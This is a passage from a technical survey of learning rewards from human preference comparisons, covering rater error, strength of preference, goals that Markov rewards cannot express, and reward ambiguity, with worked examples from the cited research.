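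The evidence on fatigue is weaker. In the delivery experiments, training people on regret had no effect once they moved to a new game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the work had tired them. Those raters reported more difficulty focusing than the ones trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale). But 2.4 is near the easy end, and the control group already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session shift labels in a consistent direction, which would be worse than making them more erratic.

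### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose careful raters would choose clip A over clip B 80% of the time, but on one pair in five a tired rater presses the right-hand key without looking. If the program places A on either side at random, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. The careless answers then favour neither clip, and with enough comparisons the program will rank A above B. But it will estimate the gap in reward as 1.05 instead of 1.39 unless the fit includes an error term like the one in the 2017 experiments.

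If two clips are equally good and A is always on the left, the same habit gives A only 40% of the wins. A hundred answers might leave some doubt about which clip is better, but ten thousand would leave almost none, and the program would wrongly score B higher. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against this by randomising the order within each pair.

Wu tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' comparisons. Swapping a random 10% of labels lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers required swapping about 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss this shrinking gap.

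Which pairs were mislabelled also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because people hesitate over close pairs. However, Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and a rater who guesses gets about half of them right, so ordinary hesitation should do less harm.

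Systematic error is harder to remove when nobody knows its source. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in one dataset gave requests lower harm scores, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters may partly select for severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

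Assuming the wrong model of choice is also a systematic error. If raters judge a clip by where it leads, but the program assumes they only add up the rewards within it, more comparisons will increase the program's confidence in a distorted reward. The distortion does not always affect behaviour. In the delivery game, both models led to near-optimal driving once they had enough judgements, because the partial return model's reward was close enough to the true one to favour nearly the same moves. It was that close only because the researchers already knew the true reward and could see which comparisons were missing.

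## Strength of preference, which comparisons do not record

When a rater rejects an answer for recommending a dangerous dose of a drug, the database stores one win for the other answer, just as it does when a rater rejects an answer for a typo. Such feedback is ordinal, meaning that it records which of two answers the rater preferred but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also records how much, as a number that people can add up and compare across prompts.

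On a single prompt, a system should give the better answer however strong the preference for it is. Strength matters when the system can't give the better answer to every prompt. Training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, so a change that improves some answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss than at the start.

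Strength of preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Everyone may agree on the order of the three outcomes and still not know which action to take, because that depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the other two.

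### Why comparisons cannot settle the trade

In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B does better on two other prompts, with gains in spelling and style worth 0.2 each. B wins two comparisons out of three, but A is better overall by 99.6.

They prove that no algorithm can reliably avoid this mistake if it has only ordinal data. Suppose each of two models gives the better answer to one of two prompts. One developer cares mostly about the first prompt and another mostly about the second. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical comparisons, however many they make. The algorithm must therefore choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

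The proof considers one developer's preferences at a time, so it doesn't depend on raters disagreeing. It assumes that the algorithm must choose between the two models. If a third model gave the better answer to both prompts, the comparisons would be enough to identify it. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible set of preferences. An algorithm that counts all wins equally will often choose well if the stakes are similar from prompt to prompt.

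### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a remedy from experimental economics. They asked raters for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If a rater would pay w to move from answer y to answer y′, the program fits the reward by minimising

Σ [ r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w ]²

An improvement worth $5 to the rater then counts as much as five improvements worth $1 each. The researchers prove that, with enough accurate labels, maximising this reward always leads to the most preferred model. The proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a rater no matter how much they have already spent.

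Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and Upwork freelancers, made over 25,000 such judgements on chatbot answers. They reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer than only choosing the better answer. One labeller valued an improvement at 6.34 when the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The difference between two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family" was valued at only 0.13.

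The researchers then trained one model on these amounts and another on the choices alone, and compared each model's reward gaps with amounts it had not seen. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. This shows that the amounts follow a pattern a model can learn, but it doesn't show that the pattern reflects importance. The test treated the labellers' own amounts as correct, and only one of the models had trained on such amounts. The result could have been similar if labellers had simply paid more for longer answers.

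A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. The method using amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the method using amounts succeeded 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Ordinary DPO's high overall score suggests that counting wins is often good enough. The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one because it looked promising, which may have inflated the result.

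They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways. With simulated labels that gave the exact reward gaps, the cardinal method achieved 50% more reward than DPO, but no human labeller is that precise. The table gives the results with the real labels.

| Measure | DPO on choices | DPO on amounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
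| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the cardinal method gives up some style for substance. But the differences are mostly small and are reported without error margins, and in the first row both models do little better than chance. The results also depend heavily on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the cardinal method's first figure rose from 51.6% to 65.0%, and with a stronger one it fell to 34.0%. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

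Raters in this study said what they would pay but paid nothing. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which stated and real payments were not very different. If raters exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the order of the models would stay the same. The order could change if they exaggerated more on some subjects than others, for instance by naming large sums for safety because that seems the responsible thing to say. The raters were also valuing answers to other people's questions. A lay rater who doesn't notice the dangerous dose will base the amount only on how well the answer is written.

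Five labellers are too few to show how a larger crowd would use the scale. One person labelled each training example, and a separate check found agreement of only about 67%. To combine the labels, the researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for people who use larger numbers, but it removes any real differences between labellers in how much they thought was at stake.

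### Grades instead of prices

Many datasets already record strength of preference in coarse grades. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) states that people find it hard to report exact values and often find it easier to choose between "strong" and "weak". Most developers discard such grades before fitting a reward function.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use graded preferences. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss to push for a larger reward gap when raters called an answer "significantly better". The developers of the HelpSteer2 dataset instead multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade. In both methods, the designer picks the numbers. Afsharrad and colleagues learn from the data how large a reward gap corresponds to each grade, and their models predicted raters' grades to within one level about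 85% of the time.

The practical benefit of training on preference strength is unclear. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it brought diminishing improvements. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the multiplied loss, citing evidence that it works better than either the plain loss or the margin.

Grades do carry some information. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked how often a HelpSteer3 rater agreed with the other raters of a pair when those others were unanimous. The rater agreed 96.4% of the time when the others had only a weak preference, and in essentially all of about 3,900 cases when their preference was stronger. All these figures are high because the pairs were chosen for unanimity among the other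 raters, so they are weak evidence of how well grades work on disputed pairs.

A short scale also limits how much one prompt can count. If the medical correction gets a weight of 3 and each spelling correction a weight of 1, four spelling corrections outweigh the medical one, even though their original values total 0.8 and the medical correction's is 100.

### Queries as voters and skills as candidates

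Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, used voting theory to calculate how much can be lost by using ordinal data. They treat a pretrained language model as a collection of skills, such as answering directly or checking every step. Further training teaches the model which skill to use for which query. Since the model can't tell every kind of query apart, it often has to use one skill for a mixed group. In their analogy, the queries are voters and the skills are candidates. Between two skills, a query's vote goes to the one that answers it better.

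Their simplest example has three queries that the model cannot tell apart and three skills. The values below are one set that fits it.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Skill B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Skill C does not give the best answer to any query, but it is the best choice overall. Standard RLHF in effect counts how many alternatives each skill beats on each query, a rule known as the Borda count. Skill A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training favours A.

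A better rule would not solve the problem. Suppose C's values were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Every comparison would come out the same way, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice. An algorithm given only the comparisons can't distinguish this case from the original one.

Zhao and colleagues measure the shortfall by dividing the average value of the best achievable model by that of the trained one. Their main theorem is that, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is a set of values for which this ratio is at least proportional to the square root of the number of skills. This is true even if the algorithm has unlimited, error-free comparisons and can request new ones during training. The theorem assumes that queries far outnumber both the skills and the categories of query that the model can distinguish.

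A numerical example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 skills, and its queries fall into 10 equal groups that it cannot tell apart, each with a different best skill. The algorithm uses all the comparisons to set how often the model uses each skill. At least one group's best skill will be used no more than 10% of the time.

Now suppose this neglected group has the most at stake. Its best skill is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing, while for all other queries every skill is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences in value keep the comparisons exactly as they were. The best policy uses the neglected skill for everything and earns

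0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The trained model earns at most

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The best policy is therefore at least 5.7 times better. With 10,000 skills and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 51.

The theorem shows that collecting more comparisons, or cleaner ones, will not always be enough. The example is a worst case, since it puts the high stakes exactly where the algorithm has chosen badly. The theorem doesn't show that real users' values are arranged like this, and nobody knows how to count the skills in a real model.

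Adding a little cardinal feedback, which records how strong a preference is, could help a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the ratio below a fixed limit, however many skills there are, if it also uses some exact values. The number of values needed is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of skills. The researchers suggest that raters could flag especially poor answers or say how much better one answer is than another. Raters could also record a tie unless one answer is much better, but this would suit only tasks with a simple notion of success.

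### Why backtracking might lose

Zhao and colleagues think the problem is especially serious for reasoning. A model that backtracks stops to question a step and sometimes tries another approach. This wastes the reader's time on an easy problem, but on a hard one it can correct a wrong answer. Backtracking would then be like skill C, making answers slightly worse on most queries and much better on a few. A model that could predict its mistakes could backtrack only when it was about to make one. But when the researchers had an AI model classify the backtracking in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to ten questions, it classified the vast majority as serving no purpose.

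To test whether raters would penalise backtracking, researchers took questions from a set of reasoning problems and a set of maths problems, and paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the rater. On the maths problems, it preferred the direct answer 78% of the time under detailed instructions and 94% under brief ones. On the reasoning problems, the figures were 52% and 70%. The preference remained when the researchers used the shortest available answer of each kind, so length doesn't fully explain it.

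This test supports the first half of the argument, that backtracking loses when it turns out to be unnecessary. It doesn't show that backtracking would lose across a normal mix of problems, because both answers in every pair were correct. Real comparisons would include pairs in which only the backtracking answer was right and should win. No people took part in the test. The effect also requires raters to see the working, since someone who sees only two correct final answers has no reason to prefer the direct one.

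### Whether mistakes reveal strength

Both impossibility theorems assume that raters never make mistakes. If raters make fewer mistakes as the gap in value between two options grows, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) sets out the economic theory behind this idea.

If choices really follow this model, the shortfall no longer has to grow with the number of options. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that the best candidate is then worth at most

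β (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times as much as the Borda winner, where values lie between 0 and 1 and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The limit is about 2.2 for β = 1 and 5.1 for β = 5, so it gets weaker as voters become more accurate. Alipour and Goyal had human voters in mind, but the mathematics also covers a model that must use one skill for all queries.

The reply depends on the exact link between value and mistakes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes two equivalent ways of writing the model. Each option has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. The logarithm of the strength is called its utility. If the logarithm is what people care about, choice frequencies reveal differences in value, and these can be added up across prompts. But the strength itself could be what they care about. The chance that answer 1 wins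 would then be

value of 1 / (value of 1 + value of 2)

Answers worth 0.9 and 0.3 would split the choices 75 to 25, and so would answers worth 0.009 and 0.003. The frequencies depend only on the ratio of values within each prompt, so they are the same when a hundred times more is at stake. For this version of the model, Zhao and colleagues proved in their Theorem 3.4 that the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of skills, which is faster than the square root in their main theorem. The faster growth comes from using queries with very different stakes, not from mistakes. The main theorem still holds if every query has the same total value to share among the skills.

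Even with the usual link, mistakes must depend on the size of the gap in the same way for every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues write the more general case as

P(1 beats 2) = σ( (r₁ − r₂) / q )

where q measures how noisy judgements are on that prompt. Choices reveal only the fraction, so a gap ten times larger with ten times the noise looks the same. This is a particular problem with lay raters, who may find the most important differences the hardest to judge. Suppose correcting a typo is worth 0.2 and almost everyone notices it, so that q is 0.04 and 99% choose the corrected answer. Correcting the dose is worth 100, but many raters are unsure which dose is right, so that q is 72 and only 80% choose correctly. An ordinary fit, which assumes the same noise everywhere, gives the typo a gap of 5 and the dose a gap of 1.39.

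Choice frequencies cannot exceed 100%, so they barely distinguish between two errors that raters notice easily. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose the answer without the obvious spelling mistake and nearly everyone would choose the accurate medical advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. If 99% of raters prefer the corrected spelling, the reward gap is about 4.6. A medical correction worth 500 times as much would need a gap of about 2,300, which implies an error rate too small for any dataset to measure.

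A reward model's good fit to people's choices doesn't show that the gaps between its rewards measure importance. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two sources. A developer can arrange this by drawing the winners from a strong model and the losers from a weak one. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers, regardless of how much the difference between answers matters to a user.

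Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair, which can't distinguish a 60% preference from a 99% one. The reward model can partly make up for this by pooling similar pairs. If it groups a thousand pairs that differ by a typo, the share won by the typo-free response approximates how often labellers prefer typo-free responses in general. But a rare medical error appears in few pairs, so the estimated strength of the preference against it depends on which other pairs the model groups with it.

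Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much extra labels help, using a dataset in which four people had judged each pair of chatbot answers. They trained reward models to leave a larger gap between the scores of two answers when the preference was stronger. Measuring strength by agreement among the four raters improved results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3.0 points. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times were not useful. Agreement among raters can therefore be a better guide than what raters say about their own certainty, but measuring it took four labels per pair. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model ranks the better answer higher, so the improvement does not show that the sizes of the learned gaps match how much each choice matters.

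## Goals that a learned score cannot represent

Learning a reward function from a rater's answers can fail even if the rater sees everything that happened, never makes a mistake and reports how strong each preference is. The rater may have a goal that no reward function of the chosen kind can represent, or several reward functions may fit the answers equally well but lead to different behaviour.

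Most reward learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and sometimes what immediately follows, not on earlier steps. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and notes that many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward.

### Two rooms and two buttons

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through rewards alone. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of situations and actions that result. A ranking of policies might, for instance, put an agent that walks into a fire below one that never leaves the start. Ranking trajectories is closest to what a rater does when comparing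 clips. For each of the three kinds of task, the paper proves that there are examples no Markov reward can express.

Their simplest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions. Picture the states as rooms, each with a red and a green button, and suppose that pressing either button moves the agent to the other room. Alice wants the agent to use a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. Let the rewards for red and green be a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second. Then

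(a + d) + (b + c) = (a + c) + (b + d)

The left side is the total score of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the total score of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. But both sides add the same four numbers, so they are equal. Discounting later rewards doesn't change this, because it shrinks both sides equally.

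Even a perfect rater's answers would have no effect on such a reward. Suppose raters always choose a two-colour clip over a one-colour clip, and every such pair appears equally often. The four gaps between scores must add up to zero, so the program can make one gap favour the two-colour clip only by making others favour the one-colour clip. The usual loss is smallest when all four gaps are zero, so the fitted model predicts a 50% chance for each clip in every pair, even though the raters always agreed.

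Abel and colleagues give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and found that in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that no reward can express are therefore not isolated cases, although few people have goals that resemble a random set of policies.

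The two-room problem disappears if the state includes the last button pressed. The agent can then earn a point whenever it changes colour.

### When one score is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can represent. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries, where each lottery gives the chances of various histories. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

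- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
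- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor between 0 and 1. It can weaken the preference or erase it but never reverse it.

The first four are the classical conditions of expected utility theory, and they guarantee a score u for whole histories. The fifth lets the program build that score one step at a time:

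u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

Here the discount γ may vary from step to step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning usually fixes it.

The two-room task fails the fifth condition. Green is better in the second room after red in the first, and red is better after green. The first step therefore reverses the preference about what follows, and no discount between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

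Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which Alice cares what the agent would do in a room it never enters. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories. This assumption seems reasonable for most purposes, though an engineer might well care what a reactor controller would do in an emergency that never happens.

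### Promises and other goals about the past

Keeping a promise has the same structure as the two-room task. Handing over £20 is good if the agent promised it and possibly foolish otherwise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives promises and narrative coherence as examples of values that a Markov reward cannot easily express, because the state has to contain every relevant fact about the past.

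A small change can be enough to make a reward function account for promises. A designer adds a marker that switches on when the agent makes a promise and off when it keeps it, and the reward function penalises the agent if the deadline passes while the marker is on. Tan and colleagues recommend tools that do this systematically, including reward machines, which track progress through the stages of a task, and temporal logic, which can state rules such as "after a promise, eventually deliver". But someone must know in advance which facts to track. Raters also have to see both the promise and whether the agent kept it, so clips of one or two seconds would rarely be enough.

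A more general repair is to score whole histories. Bowling and colleagues show that the reward for a step can then be the change it makes to the score of the history so far:

r(step, given history) = u(history with the step) − u(history)

This needs only the first four conditions, but it may require remembering the entire history. It is also hard to learn because, with 10 possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20, and raters will see almost none of them. Tan and colleagues add that an unrestricted score can trivially fit any behaviour. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may value only that exact sequence of purchases.

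### Risk and limits on averages

Goals about risk can also depend on the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose its goal is a high average total with a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Always choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of 1, with no variance. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, the second policy is better. A Markov reward cannot produce it, because the agent has to treat the same choice differently depending on what came before. Adding the first number to the state solves the problem here but not in general, because variance depends on all the runs that might occur, and no score for a single run can measure it.

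Limits on an average cause a similar problem. Suppose a taxi company allows at most one hard stop per trip on average.

| Driving style | Average profit | Average hard stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | £10 | 2 |
| Moderate | £4 | 1 |
| Slow | £0 | 0 |

Moderate driving is preferred to fast driving because fast driving breaks the limit. This changes if the taxi must drive slowly on half of its trips. If it drives fast on the other half, it averages £5 and one hard stop, which the limit allows, whereas if it drives moderately, it averages only £2. Adding the same slow trips to both options reverses the preference, so the goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a more abstract example.

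A single score would have to deduct a fixed amount for each hard stop. That amount must be more than £6 to rank moderate above fast, but less than £6 to reverse the ranking when half the trips are slow, so no amount works for both. Adding information to the state or scoring whole trips wouldn't help, because the limit doesn't apply to individual trips. The company can instead keep two scores and maximise profit subject to a limit on hard stops. If the limit were one hard stop on each trip, a single score would work as long as the state included a running count of hard stops.

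Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives, most risk-sensitive tasks, or most modal tasks. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to get back to its charger, whether or not it goes there.

### Strict priorities

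Some people won't give up any amount of one value for any amount of another. Suppose a hospital will never accept extra risk to a patient's life to save time. A designer might approximate this by scoring a death at −1,000,000 and each minute saved at +1. But a treatment that saves a minute and adds a 1-in-2-million risk of death then gains 1 point and loses only 0.5 in expectation. A larger penalty lowers the risk at which the trade becomes acceptable, but some risk is always small enough. This property is called continuity, and a strict priority violates it. A large enough penalty can enforce the priority in a task with a few possible outcomes and no chance involved.

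Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn several scores in order of priority. A lower score matters only if the options do not differ clearly on the higher ones. With two scores,

P(A beats B) = P(A clearly better on score 1) + P(no clear difference on score 1) × P(A clearly better on score 2)

A gap counts as clear when it exceeds a threshold, with some random error. Suppose the thresholds are 3 for the first score and 0 for the second, and the errors follow a logistic distribution. If two treatments tie on the first score and A leads by 5 on the second, the model predicts that 95% of choices will favour A. If B leads by 6 on the first score and A keeps its lead on the second, about 95% will favour B.

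The method learns the scores, their order and the thresholds from ordinary pairwise comparisons, so comparisons can contain evidence of a priority that is lost when a single score is fitted. Hüyük and colleagues tested it on two problems inspired by cancer treatment and organ transplants, where specialists would usually make the judgements. Their model ignores small differences on the higher-priority score, so it describes people more realistically but is less strict than the hospital's rule.

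### Values with no common scale

Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better, but also deny that the two are equally good. The paper calls this a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

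A small improvement shows how a gap in a person's preferences differs from a tie. Suppose the job abroad pays £100 a year more than first advertised. Emigrating is now better than it was, but the person still can't rank it against staying. If both versions of emigrating were tied with staying, they would be as good as each other, but the better-paid version is better. A single score therefore can't represent all three judgements.

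Comparison interfaces don't handle these gaps well. If the rater marks each pair they can't rank as a tie, and the data contain one answer for each of the three pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts the better-paid job first, staying second and the original job third. It predicts that the rater will choose the better-paid job over staying 68% of the time. If the rater presses "can't tell" instead, the program discards the answer, and the network's scores rank the pair anyway.

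Tan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate score for each value. The better-paid job then beats the original one, because it is better on security and no worse on freedom, while neither version beats staying. They cite experiments showing that people have such incomplete preferences. An agent still has to act, and its choice will look like a ranking. But a system that recorded that neither option beats the other could ask the person concerned to choose, which a system with one score has no reason to do. Tan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

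| Goal | Richer state | Several scores | Score for the whole history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a promise | Yes, if designers know what to track | Not reliably | Yes, but hard to learn |
| Limit what happens in each run | Yes | Only on average | Yes |
| Limit an average over runs | No | Yes, with a constraint | No |
| Strict priority under risk | No | Yes, in a fixed order | No |
| Values with no common scale | No | Yes, if some options stay unranked | No |

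### Rewards that the answers cannot tell apart

Even when a suitable reward exists, other rewards may fit the comparisons equally well. The simplest example is adding a constant to the reward for every step, as in the delivery game. This leaves comparisons of equal-length clips unchanged, but it can make a van avoid its goal if arriving ends the run. The constant is harmless when every run has the same length.

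Comparisons that include an ending can reveal the constant, because rewards stop when the episode ends. Suppose one clip shows a single move that reaches the goal, and another shows two moves that don't. If each move earns −1, the clips total −1 and −2, and the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If each move earns +1, the totals are 1 and 2, and that chance falls to 27%.

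Christiano and colleagues used fixed-length runs to avoid revealing the task, which also prevented this problem. They shifted the average reward to zero, and if run lengths had varied, that could have changed the goal. In a task where every move earns a reward of -1, the shift would have raised that reward to 0 and left the agent no reason to finish.

A subtler change is potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a potential function Φ, which assigns a credit to every state and zero to states where the run ends. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

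new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the van's credit is minus its distance from the goal, and γ is 1. A move from five squares away to four now earns −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and a move from five to six earns −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. Over a whole trip the intermediate credits cancel, so every route to the goal from five squares away gains 5 points. The direct route goes from −5 to 0, and a seven-move detour goes from −7 to −2. The best route is therefore unchanged, and both rewards give the same comparisons between whole trips from the same start.

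Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward for every step that can happen, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare clips of every possible length and starting point. If the same raters compare only complete runs, their answers cannot rule out potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, or determine the reward for steps the agent can never reach.

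A rater who never errs reveals less than one who sometimes does, because the answers show which outcome the rater prefers but not how strongly. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe option is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a perfect rater ranks the outcomes in the same order in both cases. Comparing the gamble itself with the safe option would show whether the prize is large enough.

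Potential shaping also helps explain why a wrong model of the rater can work well. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens if people judge clips by regret while the program assumes they add up rewards. The program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one available. For the van, that is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, which is exactly the shaped reward above. An agent that maximises it always moves towards the goal. But errors in the fit can spoil this. If the four moves around a block each score 0.1 instead of 0 or less, the van earns 0.4 per lap, and circling forever can score higher than reaching the goal.

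### The same reward on a new map

Suppose a program assigns the shaped reward according to the van's square and action, so that driving east at a certain crossing scores 0 because it used to lead towards the goal. Roadworks then close the street to the east with a barrier. A van that keeps trying to drive east stays where it is and scores 0 every time, while a detour begins with a move that scores −2, so the van maximises the learned reward by staying at the barrier.

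On the old map, the van could not drive east and stay put, so no clip could show this and no comparison could determine its reward, even if the raters answered correctly. This did not matter until the map changed. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues proved the stronger result that the data may place no limit on the learned reward wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. They suggest collecting data in several environments, which would help with the van if one of the maps had a blocked street.

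Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

When more data isn't available, a developer may want to know how much the remaining ambiguity matters. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the feedback. Lazzati and Metelli choose the output whose worst possible error over the whole set is smallest, whereas most methods in effect pick one reward from the set and treat it as the truth. They also report that worst-case error, so the developer can judge whether the feedback is good enough for the purpose.

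In one example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The program uses six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much more she values a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The reward functions that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function in that set could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

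The range includes zero, so we can't tell from the feedback which policy Alice prefers, and reporting only the midpoint would hide this. The guarantee depends on the feedback being correct, since one mistaken answer can exclude the true reward from the set. The algorithm, Rob-ReL, only compares two policies, which is a much smaller problem than training a chatbot.

### What carries over to language models

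A language model's reward usually applies to a whole answer, and the reward model also reads the prompt, so within one exchange the reward already scores the whole history. It can favour a story with the ending its opening set up, or an essay that never contradicts itself, if the network learns to recognise these things. Adding a constant to the reward is also harmless, because raters compare answers to the same prompt.

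Some of these difficulties return in conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual training treats each answer as if nothing followed it, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. If raters judge only the answer in front of them, a tutor that asks a useful question will lose to one that gives the solution. If raters already consider where the conversation is heading, choosing the answer with the highest immediate score is correct, as it is for the van under the shaped reward. The comparisons alone don't show which kind of rater produced them. The constant would also matter again if a developer added up scores over a conversation, since raising every score by 1 would reward the model for prolonging the chat.

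Scoring each answer separately cannot represent goals that concern many answers at once. When a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, every number deserves the same score, so a model that always says 7 scores as well as one that picks at random. Similarly, a company that wants its chatbot to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests needs to measure the refusal rate separately. Strict priorities and values with no common scale are also hard to represent with a score. A user who asks whether to emigrate may get a confident recommendation because one answer scored slightly higher, even if the raters who compared such answers had no preference between the two lives.

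## One reward from raters who disagree

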